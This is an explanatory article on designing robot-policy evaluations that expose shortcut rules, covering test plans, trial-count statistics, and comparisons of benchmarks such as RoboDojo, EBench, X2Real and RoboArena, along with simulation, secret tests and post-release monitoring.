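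Together, the four small policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, or 94.8%. The reported score for X-VLA, which has about 900 million parameters and was trained on a broad range of real and simulated data, was 92 of 96, or 95.8%. The audit's earlier small model, trained on real recordings, scored 0.0% on the same four tasks. That model also differed in size and design, but the contrast suggests how much a score can depend on the source of the training data.

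The researchers wanted to show only that a high-scoring small policy could exist, so they adjusted the program that made the demonstrations until it produced one. The small policies' score is therefore not an estimate of how well they would do elsewhere. The researchers also don't claim that their policies are better than X-VLA, which may have reached its score through real generalisation, though the score alone cannot show whether it did.

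X-VLA's 95.8% is hard to compare with other results. According to *H-VLA* (2026), X-VLA's evaluation allowed 1,200 steps per trial instead of the standard 60, ended each trial at the first success, and changed a camera setting for one task. With the standard 60 steps, X-VLA succeeded in 59.7% of Jiang and colleagues' trials on the stacking task. The small policy for that task succeeded in all 24 of its trials under the benchmark's step limit.

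This fourth question matters only where a benchmark's difficulty depends on a large difference between training and test. The standard training data for LIBERO, CALVIN, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 already cover the test or come close to it, so a high score on these benchmarks is not evidence that a policy has overcome such a difference. For SimplerEnv, Jiang and colleagues recommend either restricting the training data or requiring every entrant to report how close its data are to the test.

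## How to design an evaluation that exposes a proxy

An audit finds a benchmark's weaknesses after people have relied on its scores. The designer of a new evaluation can avoid many of these weaknesses by working out beforehand which narrow rules could earn a good score and which conditions would make those rules fail.

### A test plan for the red mug

Suppose a robot has learned from recordings in which a red mug always stood on the left of a table, beside a plate. A buyer wants to know whether it can find mugs. The evaluator might write this plan before running any trials:

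| Step | Entry for the red mug |
|---|---|
| State the claim and its conditions | The robot picks up a mug of any colour, anywhere within reach on this table, under the room's usual lights, in at least 80% of attempts |
| List cheaper rules that could pass | Return to the left side; go to the red thing; go to the thing beside the plate |
| Find conditions where the rules disagree | Blue mug on the right, red bowl at the back, plate and can at the front, nothing on the left |
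| Fix the success check and the number of trials | Mug clear of the table for five seconds; 20 trials in the training layout, 20 with one change, 20 with several |
| Run a baseline without the ability | A program that moves the arm to the left side without using the camera |
| Report results by condition | Successes, and the place where the gripper first closed, for each kind of layout |

Designing an evaluation starts with stating the claim to be tested, because the claim determines what a success is evidence of. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid. Every time the robot put a box on a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. These successes are evidence that the robot can move boxes to shelves, but not that it can grasp a box.

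In the layout with several changes, a robot that returns to the left side reaches bare table, one that follows red reaches the bowl, and one that follows the plate reaches the can. A single trial can distinguish all three rules from finding the mug. The mug's place and colour should change between trials, because otherwise a robot that always goes right would pass. The layouts with one change are still necessary, because a robot that fails only when everything changes at once may have failed just because the scene was unfamiliar.

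Fixing the number of trials in advance stops the evaluator from ending the test when the results look good. A robot with a true success rate of 60% has a 17% chance of at least eight successes in ten trials. If the evaluator runs a second batch of ten whenever the first falls short, and reports the better batch, the chance rises to 31%. An evaluator who wants to stop early can use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated looks at the data. *AnyRank* (2026) uses this approach to rank policies. The person scoring the trials also shouldn't know which policy is running, since scoring errors can favour one policy over another.

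Like the programmed arm that Allada and colleagues ran in LIBERO, the arm without a camera shows which layouts a robot could pass without finding the mug. A person steering the same arm remotely is a useful control at the other extreme, because if they can't do the task, the robot's failure is weak evidence about its vision.

An evaluation needs to report results separately for each condition because the average depends on the mix of trials. A robot might succeed 95% of the time when the mug is in its usual place and 5% of the time when the mug is elsewhere. Its average would be 86% if nine in ten trials used the usual place, but 50% if only half did.

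### Why the choice of conditions matters more than the number of trials

Comparing two policies takes many trials. If their real success rates are p₁ and p₂, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 60% and 80%, n is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 trials per policy. Matched scenes and a paired test usually reduce this number.

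Measuring a success rate precisely can take many trials. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a result of 90% over 70 trials is compatible with a true rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 trials, the range narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that published evaluations usually run fewer than 15 trials per task. Even with 15 trials, 12 successes are compatible with any true rate from 52% to 96%.

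A recalled location is much easier to detect. Suppose the evaluator moves the mug to five new places and the robot misses every time. If its real success rate with moved mugs were 80%, the probability of five independent failures would be 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Five hundred more trials with the mug on the left would not reveal the problem, because the recalled location would still be correct.

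The five failures rule out a success rate of 80%, but the real rate could still be as high as 45%, by a 95% bound. They also don't identify the rule, so the evaluator still needs the record of where the gripper closed. The calculation requires independent trials, so the five places shouldn't, for example, all lie in the same shadow.

### Letting earlier results choose the next trial

An evaluator may suspect several factors without knowing which combinations cause failures. Liao and colleagues trained the VLA π₀ on three tasks with a real arm, such as setting a cup upright. They varied the object's position (121 grid points), the table's height (three values) and the external camera's position (three values). They tested every combination that the arm's reach and the objects allowed, which took 2,331 trials, or roughly 39 hours at about a minute each.

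They then used these recorded results to simulate evaluators who had time for only 100 trials. The program starts with 30 random trials and fits a statistical model that predicts how well the robot will do in every untested combination. It uses the model to choose the next trial, adds the result, and repeats. In the version that worked best overall, the model is a group of small neural networks, and the program prefers trials on which they disagree:

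value of a trial = H(average prediction) − average of H(each network's prediction)

H is entropy, as before. Suppose every network predicts a 50% chance of success at one position. They agree that the robot is unreliable there, so the value of another trial is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. At a different position, half of the networks predict 95% and the other half 5%. The average is still 50%, but each network is nearly certain, so the value is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. The program chooses the second position because the result will show which networks are wrong. (The real trials had scores for partial progress, but the principle is the same.)

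This kind of selection typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100 than random testing to predict the robot's performance equally well. Object position affected performance most, followed by camera position and then table height. Liao and colleagues point out that this order depends on the size of the changes. The untrained object positions were about 15 cm from the trained ones, and the new camera position was about 75 cm from the old one, while the new table height differed by only 2.5 cm.

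Efficient selection reduces the work of testing suspected proxies, but the program can choose only among factors that somebody has listed. If the robot finds the cup by looking for a bowl next to it, and nobody varies the bowl, all 2,331 trials could fail to reveal the shortcut.

### Changing many things at once

Large benchmarks often change many things together, which requires less guessing about the proxy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, present 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. For 12 of the simulated tasks, the policies learn mostly from recordings in one standard setting. Half of the test trials use that setting, and the other half randomise the background, lighting, clutter and objects. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit:

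| Policy | Standard setting | Randomised scenes | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 21.98 | 1.57 | 93% |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.25 | 6.98 | 67% |
| π₀.₅ | 20.92 | 5.82 | 72% |
| X-VLA | 17.92 | 3.04 | 83% |

The policy that did best in the standard setting came last of these four in randomised scenes, so a buyer who saw only the standard results might have picked the wrong one. But everything changed at once, so the results don't show whether a policy depended on the background, the lighting or the particular objects. Finding that out would require trials that change one of them at a time.

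*EBench* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these causes. Its 26 simulated tasks include mobile and two-armed work. The tests change the background, the objects or the wording of the instruction separately, then all three together. No test object, scene texture or wording appears in the training data. π₀.₅ had the highest success rate, 41.0% on the test set and 44.9% in familiar conditions.

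π₀.₅ thus kept 91% of its success rate in EBench but only 28% of its score in RoboDojo's randomised scenes. The training data probably explain much of this difference. EBench's recordings already vary the background, objects and wording, so a rule tied to one background would fail during training. RoboDojo supplies only 100 recordings from varied scenes, and they show other tasks. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and amounts of clutter, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

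EBench's four kinds of change do not include moving the object or asking for a different task in the same scene. The reworded instructions in EBench and LIBERO-Plus do not test whether a policy uses the instruction.

*X2Real Technical Report* (2026), by the company X Square Robot, describes 44 simulated tasks. The developers recorded the training data in a simulated green booth. The test scenes look different, and in some tasks the objects, layouts, instructions, camera and gripper also change. The best policy succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in new ones. That policy is X Square Robot's own unreleased model, so an outside group should repeat the ranking before anyone relies on it.

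### Letting evaluators choose the scene

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities tested policies on the same model of robot arm, choosing their own tasks and scenes rather than following a central list. For each comparison, a server assigns two policies without revealing their names. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scores their progress, picks the better one and explains the choice.

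The simplest way to turn these choices into a ranking is to assign each policy a strength and predict the choices with the same formula that a reward model uses for pairs of video clips. This formula treats every comparison alike, although a task that is too easy or too hard for both policies reveals little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for task difficulty, which the program also estimates from the evaluators' choices.

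RoboArena collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, it also ran all seven policies on every task, 4,284 trials in total, and used the results as a reference ranking. The ranking from the comparisons was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference came from the same tasks and scenes as the comparisons.

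A policy that relies on a remembered location should lose many comparisons when every evaluator arranges a different table. The ranking alone doesn't show why it lost, though the written explanations may help. Even if both policies use the same shortcut, one still wins. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller, targeted tests for studying one factor at a time. *RoboColosseum* (2026) raises the same limitation and also notes that RoboArena uses only one type of robot.

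Atreya and colleagues had not tested what would happen if evaluators were dishonest. In June 2026, Pertsch reported some evidence of manipulation and said that the maintainers had taken steps against it (*Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered to assess policies but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons.

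Unfinished comparisons can distort a ranking even if every finished one is scored honestly. Suppose a team recognises its own policy by the way the robot moves, and abandons half of the comparisons that the policy is losing. A policy with a true win rate of 50% would then appear to win 67% of the time. A server could reduce this problem by counting abandoned comparisons as losses for the team's own policy, though this would also penalise an honest team whose robot broke.

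The five designs suit different purposes:

| Design | What it varies | What it holds back | Cost | Main weakness for finding a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active testing | Object position, table height, camera position | Some values of each factor are absent from training | 100 real trials, or under two hours | Misses factors that nobody listed |
| RoboDojo | Background, lighting, clutter and objects together | Hidden layouts, used as a check | 180 real trials in 202 minutes, plus simulation | Cannot tell which change caused a failure |
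| EBench | Background, objects and wording, separately and together | Test objects, textures and wordings, though these are now public | About 30 minutes on eight graphics cards for the validation set | No separate test of object position or of a changed task |
| X2Real | Appearance, task details, camera and gripper | Newly generated scenes | Simulation only | Often changes several things together |
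| RoboArena | Whatever evaluators choose | Names of the policies | About 100 comparisons, or 200 real trials, for seven policies | Cannot isolate one factor |

### Simulated and real trials

A simulator can move a mug by exactly 10 cm and leave everything else unchanged, which is hard to do on a real table. But a robot can fail in simulation for reasons that don't exist in reality. X Square Robot tested one policy, trained only on real recordings, on eight real tasks and on simulated copies of them. The simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.84 for partial-credit scores and 0.74 for success rates. In one task, the robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials and in none of the simulated ones. After a failed attempt in the simulator, the legs of the glasses could fold, and the policy could not recover.

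Because this correlation is across tasks for one policy, it is evidence that the simulator can show which tasks are hard for this policy, but not that it would rank two policies correctly.

Evidence is mixed on whether simulation ranks policies in the same order as real robots. RoboDojo has simulated and real results for ten policies, and the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.58. π₀.₅ came first in both, while InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation and second on real robots. RoboDojo did not match its simulated tasks to the real ones, so some of the disagreement may come from the tasks. *MESA* reproduced RoboArena's real-robot ranking in simulation with two policies swapped, but only after retraining the policies on simulated data. The versions trained on real data succeeded too rarely in the simulator to rank. NVIDIA reports that results on its own simulated benchmark, RoboLab,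 correlate strongly with those on RoboArena.

A high correlation between predicted and real results can depend on a single bad policy. *AnyRank* compared real results for seven RoboArena policies with predictions from generated videos. The correlation was high largely because one policy was much worse than the rest, and the predictions were little help in ordering the other six. A separate set of 20 real trials per policy did not order those six well either, so a small real test isn't necessarily better than a simulated one.

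Simulated and real trials work well together for finding proxies. An evaluator can search thousands of simulated layouts for suspicious failures, then repeat the worst few on a real arm. The real stage can be short, because a policy that returns to the old place should do so within five trials. A simulator can still miss a problem if its designers left out the relevant condition. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, from Understanding Robots, describes how Fetch Robotics assumed in simulation that warehouse workers would always go to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, which greatly affected how well the company's algorithms performed.

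### Public and secret tests

A public test lets outsiders find its mistakes. Song and colleagues found the faulty success checks in RoboDojo because they could read its code. But developers can also adjust their policies to a public test. EBench's test objects were absent from its training data when the benchmark appeared, but now that they are public, a developer could train on them.

RoboDojo combines the two approaches. It ranks policies on public layouts and then checks them on hidden ones, which should expose a policy that works only on the published scenes. To get a verified entry, developers must also release the trained policy and its code. Three people score each real trial independently without knowing which policy they are watching, and anyone can inspect the videos. These rules make tuning to the test harder to hide. Developers can still gradually overfit to a secret test, because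 they learn something from each score.

Another option is to generate new scenes for each test. In the humanoid benchmark Laurente-Ticong describes, each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) explains that the scored trials then use ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. A model therefore can't pass by writing down where an object was during practice. But the generator has limits, as LIBERO's does. If every generated kitchen has the mug on the left, adding more kitchens will not expose a robot that always reaches left.

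### Averages and worst cases

In that humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average of the nine models, 71.0 out of 100, but none of them put a single item of laundry into the washing machine. A buyer who wants a robot for laundry would learn more from that failure than from the average. Similarly, InternVLA-A1 succeeded in 27.6% of all test trials in EBench, but this average combines 35.9% on mobile tasks with 5.0% on dexterous tasks at a fixed table.

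When a benchmark averages scores across tasks, its ranking can also depend on which tasks it includes. RoboDojo's best simulated success rate was 8.8% in early July 2026, compared with 76.0% for people operating the simulated robot. *XPolicyLab* (2026) lists a new leader with 14.9% on 4 August, and GPT-6 Astra later briefly took first place. Understanding Robots found that GPT-6 Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. A different policy might have come first if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks.

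These scores are already dated. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best policy for each of five benchmarks could complete 43% of the tasks at least 80% of the time in November, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in these figures. Even so, when averages rise this fast, it is more important to check which conditions have improved.

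Sometimes the condition in which a policy does worst suggests what the proxy is. X2Real tests several kinds of instruction. In new conditions, its best policy succeeded 52.5% of the time when the instruction contained "and", 57.5% with "or", 75.0% with confusing details, and 2.5% with a negation. The average of the four figures, 47%, hides the failure on negation. A policy that goes to whatever object the instruction names, even one it is told to avoid, would be expected to fail this way. Only a record of which object the arm approached could confirm this explanation.

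The worst result across several conditions is noisier than the average. Suppose a robot has a true success rate of 80% in each of ten conditions, and the evaluator runs ten trials in each. There is a 72% chance that at least one condition will show six successes or fewer, even though the robot is no weaker there. The evaluator should therefore repeat the worst condition with fresh trials before reporting it as a weakness. Zero successes in ten trials calls for less caution, since a robot with an 80% success rate would produce that result in about one of every ten million sets of ten trials.

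### Conditions that nobody tested

No finite test can cover every condition, so a robot that passes all of these tests may still use a proxy that fails in untested conditions. Understanding Robots describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every surface until it met a carpet with extremely high friction. Testing it on hundreds of smooth floors might not have revealed this problem.

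A developer can respond by narrowing the claim from "This robot can find mugs", which covers every kitchen in the world, to "This robot picks up the six kinds of mug we tested, anywhere on a clear table, in daylight or under a ceiling lamp", which a test can support fairly well. The narrower claim is in effect an operational design domain for a robot arm. It is useful only if someone keeps the robot within those conditions. One safeguard is to have the robot stop and ask for help when it doesn't recognise the mug, but that safeguard needs its own test.

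Monitoring the robot after release can reveal conditions that the evaluator never thought of. The developer needs to record the instruction, the camera images, where the gripper closed and the result. Suppose the developer has claimed a 90% success rate. A robot with that rate has only about a 2.5% chance of failing ten or more times in 50 independent uses. Ten failures are therefore a good reason to investigate, although a developer who checks 50 uses every week should expect about one false alarm in 40 weeks. Grouping failures by location, object and lighting can show a problem sooner. If eight of the ten failures happened at one customer's dark table, that pattern is more informative than the total.

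Monitoring can't rely on complaints alone, because a warehouse robot may put away the wrong box without anyone reporting it. The developer should also check a random sample of apparent successes. When monitoring reveals a new kind of failure, the developer can add the condition in which it occurred to the next test. Fauna's engineers did this by going back to their office and buying many carpets.

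How much a developer can leave to monitoring depends on how much harm a failure could do. A household robot that reaches for an empty spot wastes a few seconds, so its developer can reasonably learn from failures in use. A self-driving car may kill someone the first time it fails to detect a pedestrian, so its developer needs to search much harder for failures before release and keep the car out of untested conditions.
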